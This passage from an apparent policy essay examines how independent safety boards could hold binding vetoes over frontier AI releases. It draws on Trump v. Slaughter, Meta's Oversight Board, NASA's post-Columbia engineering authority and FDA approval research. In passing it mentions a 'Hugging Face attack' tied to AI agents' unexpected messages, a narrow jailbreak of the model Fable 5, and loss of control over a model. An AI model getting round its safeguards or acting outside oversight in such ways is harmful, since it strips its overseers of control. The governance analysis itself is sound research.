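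American courts have also become much less willing to protect independent agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. In *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to extend that protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and she sued. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

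In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, and that officials who use it answer to the public only if the president can dismiss them. The three dissenting justices replied that the decision upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. In a separate case that day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow and says the Court faulted the administration for not letting a governor argue her case.

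The *Slaughter* decision does not apply to private companies, so a developer can protect its safety board from dismissal more firmly than Congress can protect the FTC. By contrast, the president could probably dismiss at will the members of a federal agency with power to block AI releases, because the Court treats enforcing a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could still require the agency to decide by supermajority vote. On a commission balanced between the parties, decisions would then need the support of at least one member from the minority, but the requirement could also prevent the agency from acting in time.

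A private safety board meets neither Roberts's nor Tucker's standard for making officials accountable. Roberts wants an elected president to be able to remove officials, while Tucker would protect them from removal if the legislature has given them a clear goal and monitors their work.

### Whether a private body may decide while the law is absent

Abiri believes that only public institutions can settle the most important questions about AI. He cites a dispute from February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded access to Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's courage. He wants legislatures, treaties and democratic publics to decide.

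He also worries that careful private rules can make a question look settled when the public has never debated it. A respected safety board might lead legislators to conclude that they no longer need to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues share some of this concern about their own proposals, and expect markets to take developers' published answers as a sign that the problem is under control.

They still think private steps can come before legislation. For now they ask developers only to publish how they make release decisions, including who can stop a release. The next step would be contracts that give an outsider the power to stop a release, followed by a law. Their precedent for the contracts is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and could suspend or expel banks that failed its examinations,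 and the law later took over this work. They think contracts would let supervisors gain experience while legislators wrote the rules. They admit that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and that it may fail when a refusal would mean losing years of a company's work.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives practical reasons for acting soon. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so overseeing them would not require a huge expansion of government. Companies also risk breaking competition law if they share safety information directly with each other, so a public or private intermediary would be useful.

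The clearing house example only partly supports the case for private supervision. Banks had a strong reason to check each other, because one bank's failure could cause a run on the rest. Much of the harm from an AI release would fall on people outside the industry, so developers have less reason to supervise each other strictly.

Public control has its own weaknesses. Hatheway objects to leaving safety to whichever chief executive is in charge, but thinks a federal review run by intelligence officials and shaped by the industry would be no better. She proposes funding independent research institutes to test models and publish the results. In the Pentagon dispute, the public authority wanted fewer restrictions on the models. Abiri could answer that a defence ministry is not a legislature, but the case shows why some people might trust a private company's refusal more than a government's approval.

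If lawmakers have not acted, rejecting a private safety board's authority leaves the decision with management, which has no better claim to public authority and a stronger interest in the launch. This is a good reason to accept the board's refusals for now, but a weaker reason to accept its approvals. It does not justify letting the board disregard a law once one exists.

### What public participation could settle

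The public could help make the choices about values that Tucker would keep away from unelected experts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and geography, to propose principles for an AI model. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's.

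About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's. Abiri recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The experiment shows that a developer can turn public views into training rules without an obvious loss of quality. But it dealt with how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release one, and a sample of Americans does not represent users in other countries.

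A citizens' assembly would allow more discussion. Organisers select ordinary people by lot, usually adjusting the selection so that it resembles the population. The members hear from experts, debate the issue and make recommendations. In Scharpf's view, competition between candidates in elections gets in the way of an honest search for the best policy. Assembly members avoid this problem because they do not have to win votes, although the organisers can still influence them through the choice of questions and witnesses.

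An assembly could decide in advance how much extra risk of a cyberattack would be acceptable in return for a major medical benefit, whether hospitals should get access before paying customers, and which decisions the safety board must explain publicly. The safety board would then apply those answers to each model, so its members would have fewer political choices to make. The assembly could not sensibly decide whether one model's safeguards were strong enough for a launch on 1 June, because its members would need weeks to understand the tests and some of the evidence would be too dangerous to share widely.

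The assembly's authority would depend partly on who convened it. Abiri recommends making important AI rules in institutions that a society already recognises as authoritative, so an assembly set up by a legislature would have a stronger claim to authority than one organised by a developer. He also proposes that the public help write the principles that govern AI training, and that public bodies interpret them in particular cases. These bodies could build up precedents for safety boards to follow, as courts do for lawyers.

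A company can easily ignore advice it has asked for. Abiri points out that the constitution Anthropic published for its models in January 2026 does not mention the 2023 experiment. If a developer convenes an assembly on release risks, its charter could require the safety board to follow the assembly's recommendations or publish its reasons for not following them.

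## Keeping the members independent of the company

A developer that chooses the members of its safety board, ends their terms or sets their budget can influence the board's decisions without overriding them. Schuett and colleagues list the choices involved in designing an ethics board: who appoints the members, how long they serve, what they earn, who pays for their work and how they get information. Most of the bodies they studied only give advice. These choices matter more for a safety board with a veto, because the company has more to gain from influencing it.

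The most developed working example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta launched it in 2019, and it began work in 2020. Its 21 members include academics, lawyers and people from the media and civil society.

### Appointment

The company board can appoint the first members itself, as Axon did for its ethics board, or ask a separate formation committee to do so, as Meta did. Schuett and colleagues usually favour a committee, because choosing well takes time and expertise. For later vacancies, they think a body is more independent if its members pick their own successors. Otherwise the company could change the body's direction one appointment at a time.

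A poor choice of first members can quickly end a body. In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on AI. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Google employees petitioned against these appointments, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed it a week after the announcement. Open nominations might have brought out the objections before Google committed to the members.

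Meta chose many of the first members of its Oversight Board, as one of them recounts in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The board now recruits its own members, from candidates whom current members, Meta or the public can suggest. This protects it from Meta, but members may still choose people like themselves. The same founding member thinks the board has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe. A safety board that filled its own vacancies could come to hold a single view of AI risk, too relaxed or too alarmed, and nobody outside could correct it. Letting outside institutions, such as a national academy of sciences or a hospital association, appoint some of the members could help prevent this.

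The number of seats also affects how easily a company can win a vote. The boards that Schuett and colleagues examined had between 5 and 22 members. On a five-member safety board that decides by majority, management needs only three sympathetic members to get a launch approved, so one member's conflict of interest can decide the result. Larger boards are harder to influence this way, but qualified members are scarce and large groups find it harder to agree.

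### Terms and removal

Schuett and colleagues would allow board members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of a decision they made. Employees on an internal board rarely have such protection. In 2022, for example, Twitter fired several members of its Ethical AI team, which effectively shut the team down.

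Protection from dismissal is less useful if a member wants another term and the company decides who gets one. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can renew twice, but a committee of the Board, not Meta, recommends who stays. Limiting members to a single long term would remove the problem, but it would also keep weak members for longer.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause, protections like those American law long gave the heads of independent agencies. If one of five seats falls vacant each year, even a company that controlled every appointment would need three years to replace a majority, which is longer than most disputes over a launch would last. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) because its trustees serve only one-year terms.

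Members can also resign in protest, but this may leave the company freer than before. When most of Axon's ethics board resigned over the Taser drones in 2022, they drew public attention to the drones but also let the company replace its advisers. Later that year, Axon created the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which has a narrower role, giving feedback on a limited number of products.

If launches needed a safety board's express consent, its members could block every launch by resigning together, including launches that a full board would have approved. Too few members would remain to hold a valid vote, and nobody else could approve a release. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a vote, can bias a board towards inaction. Management can still launch when an advisory board fails to act, but not when the board's approval is required. The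 rules should give the power to appoint members to someone other than management, and require that appointer to fill vacancies within a short, fixed period.

### Pay, shares and later jobs

Some boards pay nothing beyond expenses, while others pay a fee or a full salary. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and travel costs. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable only for light or part-time roles, because few qualified people could afford to do a demanding job for free.

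Both low and high pay can weaken members' independence. If the pay is too low, most members will need another job, and for AI experts that job is often in the industry. Members who receive a large salary may hesitate to anger whoever can end it. Setting the salary at the start of a term, and having someone other than the developer pay it, reduces that pressure without lowering the pay.

Shares create a more direct conflict. If a member owns $2 million of the developer's stock and refusing a launch would cut its price by 10%, voting no would cost that member $200,000. Anthropic avoids this problem with its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) by choosing trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Members of a safety board should also be barred from owning shares in rival developers, since they could profit from an unjustified refusal. The ban may also need to cover shares in chipmakers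 and cloud companies, because their sales depend on how fast developers release and run models.

A member who owns no shares in the company may still favor it in the hope of getting a job there. A rule against working for any developer for two years after leaving the safety board would weaken that incentive. It would also discourage some good candidates, particularly researchers early in their careers, so the board might have to offer longer terms or pay members during the waiting period.

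### Budget

A board can cost from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Schuett and colleagues consider companies and philanthropists the only plausible sources of this money. A company that pays the board directly can threaten to cut its funding, so they prefer indirect funding.

Meta pays several years' funding in advance into a purpose trust, which holds money for a stated aim instead of for named people. The trust finances a separate company, Oversight Board LLC, which has contracts with the members. Meta appointed the trustees, but it cannot simply stop a member's salary after an unwelcome ruling.

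Meta is still the trust's only contributor. The founding member writing in Just Security says this has not compromised the Oversight Board's independence, but considers it a vulnerability. The pressure on the board is likely to grow as the money runs down and the next payment approaches. A safety board could avoid this cycle if its contract required the developer to top up the trust every year, so that it always held enough for the next three or four years.

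The Oversight Board has also added its co-chairs to the managers of the LLC, which handles its money, to bring strategy, budget and operations together, according to *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. This gives members more control over the resources they need, but some of the people who rule against Meta now have to worry about whether the organisation can pay its bills, a concern they were spared when members and managers were separate.

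The founding member proposes an industry-wide fund, so that no single company could threaten the budget. This would work well if one developer objected to a decision that its competitors accepted. It would be weaker if all the large developers wanted looser standards at once, as they might during a race to release similar models.

### Staff and technical expertise

Members who work a few hours a week can't check a developer's evidence by themselves. None of the external boards that Schuett and colleagues examined required full-time work, and Axon's held only two official meetings a year. Six members working 15 hours each would provide 90 hours a week, little more than two full-time employees, and a launch review may last only a few weeks.

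Staff who don't work for the company can make a board much less dependent on it. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, ran meetings, did research and drafted reports for Axon's AI ethics board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no known staff of its own. A safety board would need staff who can rerun a developer's tests and notice which ones are missing, as well as people who can write up its decisions.

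Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board can appoint experts as members, hire specialist firms or work with universities. They warn that the company may already use the same outside experts, in which case a second opinion from them adds little. They also warn that the company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes, which would be dangerous if the board could manage only a quick check.

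Hiring several outside groups does not guarantee several independent opinions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that has published conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies. One condition is that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring across the member organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs a third group, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

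Bak-Coleman adds that many of these groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. He also dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim, so his disagreement with many of these groups goes beyond their funding. The links do not show that any evaluation was wrong, and people who have worked at a developer may be better at spotting its weaknesses. But two groups that share funders and advisers could miss the same problems. A safety board could choose at least one reviewer from outside this network and have its own staff compare the results.

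### Access to information

A safety board can have a generous budget and members who are secure in their posts, and still decide wrongly because it did not see the right test results. Internal boards have better contacts and learn more about what is happening, while external boards depend on public information and whatever the company shares. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold evidence, deliver it late or bury an important result in a long document, sometimes without meaning to.

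Members should use several sources of information and check them against each other, because reports from management may be too positive and those from whistleblowers too negative. The most objective information will probably come from the company's internal auditors and from outside firms that check its work. Members can also formally request documents or get to know a few trusted employees.

Some members could also attend project meetings to learn about a problem months before a launch, when it is easier to fix. But members who spend months with a team may come to share its hopes for the product, so rotating this work would be sensible.

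Meta's Oversight Board depends less on the company for information than a safety board would. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can take their case to the Oversight Board, so Meta cannot hide a dispute from it. Members can also look at the disputed post themselves. Before a new model is launched, the public does not know what it can do and has nothing to appeal against, and the important evidence is on the developer's computers.

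Employees are the most likely substitute. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and a head of research who wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could tell the board without leaking secrets to outsiders, since the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it. This works only if staff know about and trust the board, and at least one member knows how to handle such cases.

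The safety board's contract should also give the board's staff direct access to the model and the full test records. If management supplies only a summary, members will struggle to ask about a failed test it leaves out.

### Binding rulings on posts, advice on everything else

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying could break the law. In September 2026 it ordered the company to remove two AI-manipulated videos, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). One falsely showed a Scottish politician making a remark about refugees. Meta had left it online, arguing that none of its trusted partners had flagged it and that it did not directly interfere with an election. After the ruling, Meta said it would take the video down.

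The Oversight Board also recommended wider rules on manipulated images. Meta had 60 days to respond to that advice but no duty to follow it. Meta must therefore accept the board's decision about one video but can keep the policy that allowed the video.

Yoshino and Lemos write that by July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but this includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. An older page on the Board's website, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), counts only recommendations that Meta had implemented or begun, and gives a share of 60% of more than 250. The share that changed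 what Meta does is therefore probably well below three quarters.

The Oversight Board publishes whether it upheld or overturned Meta's decision in each case. A high rate of reversals would not by itself prove that the Board has much power over Meta, because the Board selects the most difficult cases, which are not typical of Meta's decisions. Also, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, its "summary" decisions deal with posts on which Meta had already reversed its decision after the Board chose the case.

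Meta can leave the Oversight Board's recommendations unfulfilled for years. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked the company to create a way of measuring its work to protect elections and to publish the results. Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) reported that in October 2026, during another Brazilian election, the board complained that Meta still published only general activity figures, such as the number of accounts removed. Meta had also wrongly restricted advertising accounts belonging to President Lula, a case the board said should have gone to an internal team of specialists.

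The Oversight Board's record shows that a large company can repeatedly and publicly accept binding decisions from outsiders, but it supports only a limited conclusion about AI releases. Restoring or deleting one post costs Meta almost nothing, while withholding a model could cost a developer billions of dollars. The Board's recommendations are closer to a release decision in what they might cost Meta, but Meta decides whether to follow them. The Board also normally acts after a post has appeared. The founding member writing in Just Security considers such review too slow for AI and wants any new body to have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks.

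### What the Oversight Board's members advise AI companies

In 2026, several members of the Oversight Board nonetheless urged AI companies to copy parts of it. Yoshino and Lemos argue that an oversight body needs independent and representative members, standards the company can't change for convenience, and openness about its decisions and the company's responses. They call a body independent if it can bind the company, controls its own membership and has funding the company can't take back. They would also give the body a duty to act and require the company to answer its advice publicly.

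They praise Anthropic's trust as innovative but criticise its "near-total opacity", including the fact that its governing agreement was not public. They wrote in July, before the company's October filing disclosed more about the trust's powers.

Their second requirement is the hardest to apply to release decisions. The Oversight Board can apply international human rights law, which Meta did not write and governments have already accepted. No comparable body of law sets out how much extra risk of a cyberattack is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. A safety board would have to use the developer's framework, which the company may be able to rewrite, or write its own standards.

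Suzanne Nossel's Just Security article *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience as a member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A developer that gives up the power to overrule a safety board commits itself in much the same way, before it knows how tempting a particular launch will be.

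Earlier in the year, Suzanne Nossel had argued in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's statement of its model's intended values gave users no rights, no way to appeal and no independent review. She proposed an oversight body that would publish its reasoning and keep its judgements separate from commercial incentives. Her proposal mainly concerns how a model treats people during use, so it would complement a release veto, not replace one.

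These writers have an interest in the model they recommend because they belong to the Oversight Board, which says on its website that it is keen to share what it has learned with other companies. Meta is promoting the idea too. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the body as increasingly able to serve the whole industry. If AI developers adopted the model, the Oversight Board could gain work, prestige and perhaps a source of money other than Meta. Its members have been open about its faults, however. Nossel concedes that its powers are "sharply limited", and Yoshino and Lemos call it a work in progress.

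### NASA's technical authority

NASA's experience is relevant because a shuttle launch, like a model release, is a decision people have to get right beforehand. In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The official inquiry blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam.

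NASA had been trying to make its safety staff independent for decades. After three astronauts died in a fire in 1967, Congress required the agency to set up separate safety offices, but their funding remained linked to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, another inquiry called for a safety office with direct authority and enough staff of its own. NASA created the office at its headquarters, but did not give its head direct authority. In 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. NASA had still not fixed this funding arrangement by 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

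A formal right to object did not solve the problem either. NASA told the inquiry that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the investigators found safety staff who often accepted critical risks without good evidence and said little as foam kept hitting the shuttles. Managers treated the strikes as acceptable because earlier flights had returned safely. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the engineers assessing the damage had little direct contact with the mission's managers.

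The year before the accident, a task force had proposed requiring "three keys" to certify a shuttle for flight, with one each held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety group. The safety group could then have stopped any launch but not ordered one, much like a safety board with the weak form of authority. The *Columbia* inquiry did not consider this perfect, but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt flight preparations.

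The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended giving technical decisions to a new engineering authority. According to the list of duties reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards and be the only body that could grant exceptions to them. It would also analyse hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

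This separation was a response to shuttle managers deciding how much risk to accept while also trying to meet launch dates and budgets. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the inquiry, said in a report by Warwick for the aviation publication FlightGlobal. An engineer without a deadline has less reason to treat a worrying result as normal, but may also give too little weight to the problems delay causes. The programme's managers therefore still need a chance to make their case.

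Two of the proposed powers would be especially useful to a safety board. Control over exceptions would stop a developer from waiving its own safeguards as a launch approached. Control over what counts as an anomaly would help with early warnings. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, a board with access to OpenAI's test logs could have decided for itself whether to investigate the agents' unexpected messages. The board's staff might have missed the significance of those messages too.

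NASA first put the new authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. It also created an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and reviews across the agency. A task group assessing NASA's preparations to return to flight concluded that the agency had met the intent of the inquiry's management recommendations, SpaceRef reported.

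In 2006 NASA transferred the warrant holders' authority to engineering leaders at its field centres, whose chain of command is separate from the project managers'. This brings decisions closer to the engineers who know the hardware, but the centres also want their own projects to succeed. If the two chains disagree, the dispute can go up to NASA's administrator, who is responsible for safety, cost and schedule. A developer that copied this design would give its safety engineers their own budget and reporting line, but its chief executive would still settle the hardest disputes.

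## Limits on the body's power

The protections that stop a company from controlling its safety board also make a bad board harder to correct. Members whom nobody can dismiss or overrule might refuse launches to protect their own reputations, leave applications unanswered, favour a rival or use the veto to influence business strategy. The board's rules can guard against each of these abuses, but badly chosen safeguards could weaken the veto.

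### Why members may refuse too much

Fear of blame can distort a release decision. In an invented example, delaying a launch would cost the public and the company $600 million in lost benefits, while launching now might cause $60 billion of harm that the delay would prevent. Launching now is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is below 1%, because the expected harm is then less than $600 million.

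The public will blame the members for a disaster, but hardly anyone will blame them for lost benefits. If they therefore weigh harm five times as heavily, they treat the $60 billion harm as $300 billion, and their threshold for blocking a release falls to 0.2%. They would block a model with a 0.5% chance of causing the harm, even though the expected harm of $300 million is only half the cost of the delay.

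These thresholds depend on how much the delay would reduce the risk. If the extra work would only halve it, the thresholds double to 2% and 0.4%. Giving extra weight to harm can be reasonable, since many people would give up a lot of money to avoid a small chance of mass deaths. But that weight should come from a public choice, not from the members' fear of criticism.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make the same two mistakes, by approving a drug that does not work or rejecting one that does. Trials usually limit the chance of passing an ineffective drug to 2.5%. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated which limit would harm patients least overall for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2%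 and 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lax.

The reasoning appears in an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). Patients who will soon die lose little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal by missing one that works. The best limit was also well above 2.5% for some other serious conditions, such as cirrhosis of the liver (16.6%). According to the paper, trial designers took their usual error rates from other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less damage.

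This is only indirect evidence of a bias towards refusal. It shows that one fixed limit is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, but not that officials refuse drugs because they fear blame. A safety board that applied one risk threshold to every model would probably also be too strict with some and too lax with others. A commentary published by FEE, an American free-market organisation, argues that the estimates understate the harm done by caution, because expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs. Developers might likewise abandon useful models they expected a board to refuse, and nobody would count those models among its refusals.

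Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that drug-style approval would suit the most advanced AI models poorly if regulators applied it simplistically. A drug trial tests a treatment for a particular disease, whereas a general-purpose model has uses its developer never listed.

Separating the estimate of risk from the decision can expose excessive caution. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a government-led AI programme, recommends a team whose only job is to estimate risk. It cites a 1983 report in which the US National Research Council warned that mixing estimates with value judgements can distort the estimates. If a safety board's staff record a 0.5% chance of harm before the members vote, and the agreed threshold is 1%, members who refuse the launch have to explain why.

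### The mandate and the standard

A defined mandate prevents members from using their veto over releases to control other decisions, such as the company's prices or its choice of customers. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the board can approve or refuse large training runs and certain internal uses, but its authority is limited as far as possible to technical safety. If it halted the programme, policymakers would still decide whether to negotiate with a rival country. The paper concedes that safety and policy judgments are not fully separate, because concern about falling behind a rival can affect how much risk the members accept.

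A company could list the dangers that justify a refusal, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The list would make overreach easier to spot, but it might omit a danger nobody had foreseen. The rules could therefore allow the body a single 30-day refusal over an unlisted danger, while the foundation that appoints the body's members decides whether to add it.

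A published standard prevents the members from changing the requirements after they see the results. Medical researchers avoid a similar problem by registering what counts as success before a trial begins. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from OpenAI's safety framework that gives the board a broad power to reverse management's decisions "where necessary", with no test for when to use it.

AI developers have no common standard that a safety board could adopt. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers apply risk thresholds in different ways, often without a safety margin for errors in testing. They also rarely explain how to combine several moderate risks into one judgement. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

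The US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 shows the trouble that blocking a model without a clear standard can cause. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards in particular circumstances. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would work across a wide range of requests. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a rule against them would stop nearly all new releases.

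The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in a July commentary, after the model had returned, that nobody knew what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Anthropic was defending its own product, and Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but the complaint still matters because a developer cannot fix a fault that nobody has described.

A safety board could set a useful test, for example that experts must fail to find a universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours. Developers might then train models to pass that test without making them much safer. The board should therefore be able to refuse to approve a model that passes, provided it identifies a specific danger within its mandate and puts the evidence in writing.

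### Deadlines and silence

A safety board with no deadline can block a model indefinitely and never have to defend a refusal. But deadlines can lead to worse decisions. A 1992 law gave the FDA new funding from drug companies in return for faster reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines.

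Carpenter and colleagues compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times those for other drugs. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.27 times as high. They suspect that staff rushed the last stages of review, when staff consult outside advisers and settle the wording of labels.

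Fear of blame can lead regulators to approve too much, rather than make them too cautious, if delay is the more visible failure. Everyone can see at once that a decision is late, and Congress can punish the agency by cutting its funding, whereas a mistaken approval may take years to come to light.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported errors in the data and said the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The original estimate for withdrawals, 6.92, was also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.42. The original study gives drafters a reason to be careful with deadlines but does not prove that deadlines make approvals less safe.

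A safety board's review period could start only when management has supplied all the required evidence, so that management could not shorten the review by sending results late. The members could extend the period once if they gave written reasons. Missing the deadline should not reduce the board's budget, because that would recreate the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues describe. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to work without any deadline set by the developer. Fixing the period in the original contract would partly meet that concern, since management could not shorten it for an urgent launch.

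The rules also need a default for when the deadline passes without a decision. Treating silence as a refusal stops management from waiting out the deadline, but it lets the members block a launch by doing nothing. A possible compromise comes from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses AI chips that can revert to a stricter set of built-in baseline rules when their current authorisation expires.

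If the body's members failed to act on a case, the model could similarly stay at its existing level of access instead of being released by default. If 50 selected testers were using it, they could continue, but nobody else could join. Substitute members, appointed in advance by the same foundation, would then take over the case from the original members and have ten days to decide.

### Reasons, conflicts and appeals

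Written reasons make it harder for members to disguise a personal preference as a safety judgement. A refusal should identify the evidence, the part of the standard that the model failed, and the changes that would lead to approval. Approvals need reasons too, since a member hoping for an industry job might be too lenient. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to explain why they are going ahead with a model.

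The developer could start by submitting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The body's members would then answer it point by point. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot rule out unknown dangers and may create false confidence, so a well-written one should not entitle a developer to approval.

Bans on owning shares do not remove every conflict of interest. A member's spouse might work for a rival developer, or a member might advise a hospital that wants early access to the model. Members should declare such interests publicly and step aside from the case. If there is a dispute about whether a member must step aside, the other members should settle it. A substitute should take the empty seat so that the absence does not count against approval.

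The number of votes required can reflect how much damage a mistake would do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and larger majorities for decisions that may be irreversible. A five-member safety board could require three votes to approve a hosted model and four to approve publishing its weights, which would let two members block publication. The rules must specify that the larger majority applies to approval, because requiring four votes for a refusal would make dangerous releases easier.

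An appeal protects a developer from a safety board that misread a test or exceeded its mandate. Rosenbacke and colleagues list a fast right of appeal among the rules needed for any power to stop a developer, but they do not settle who should hear the appeal. If an appeal panel could approve a launch itself, the safety board would lose its exclusive authority.

The panel could instead check whether the members followed their procedure, stayed within their mandate and considered the main evidence. If they had not, it would send the case back with a deadline for a new decision. The members could then refuse again with better reasons, because exclusive authority leaves the final decision with them. Management would have little reason to appeal against an approval, so members who voted against the launch should be able to appeal.

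### Emergencies, renewal and liability

A safety board's chair may need to stop a release before the other members can meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, any worried staff member can trigger a halt, but longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people. The chair could be allowed to stop a launch for 72 hours, with the stop lapsing unless the full board confirmed it. This would let the chair prevent an immediate disaster without being able to block a model for months alone.

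An emergency may also require a release. For example, attackers might be exploiting a flaw in hospital computers that an unreleased model could help repair. If the chief executive could override the safety board in an emergency, they might soon treat a rival's launch as one. A safer rule would let one board member and one outside official jointly approve a week's access for named hospitals. The board would agree to this exception in advance, so management would gain no power to overrule it. The exception should never cover publishing the model's weights.

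Periodic renewal prevents the board's power from outlasting the reasons for it. The mandate could expire after five years unless the foundation renewed it following a public review. But if release decisions then returned to the chief executive, management could regain control just by waiting. The existing members should therefore stay in office until a replacement arrangement starts, and management should have no vote on renewal. This review would add to the protections against amending the founding documents.

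Individual refusals also need review, because better safeguards could make a refusal from March unreasonable by September. The members could reconsider each refusal every 90 days while the model remains blocked.

Liability, the risk of having to pay damages, can deter corrupt or reckless decisions, but it can also make members too cautious. Victims of a cyberattack may sue, whereas patients whom a blocked model would have helped usually cannot, so even rules that treated wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally would encourage refusals. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whichever decision is easiest to defend.

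A fairer rule would protect members from liability for honest mistakes, whether they wrongly approve or wrongly refuse a release, and make them liable for taking bribes, hiding conflicts of interest or knowingly ignoring evidence. The company should pay for their insurance in advance so it cannot cancel the cover after an unwelcome refusal.

### One veto or two

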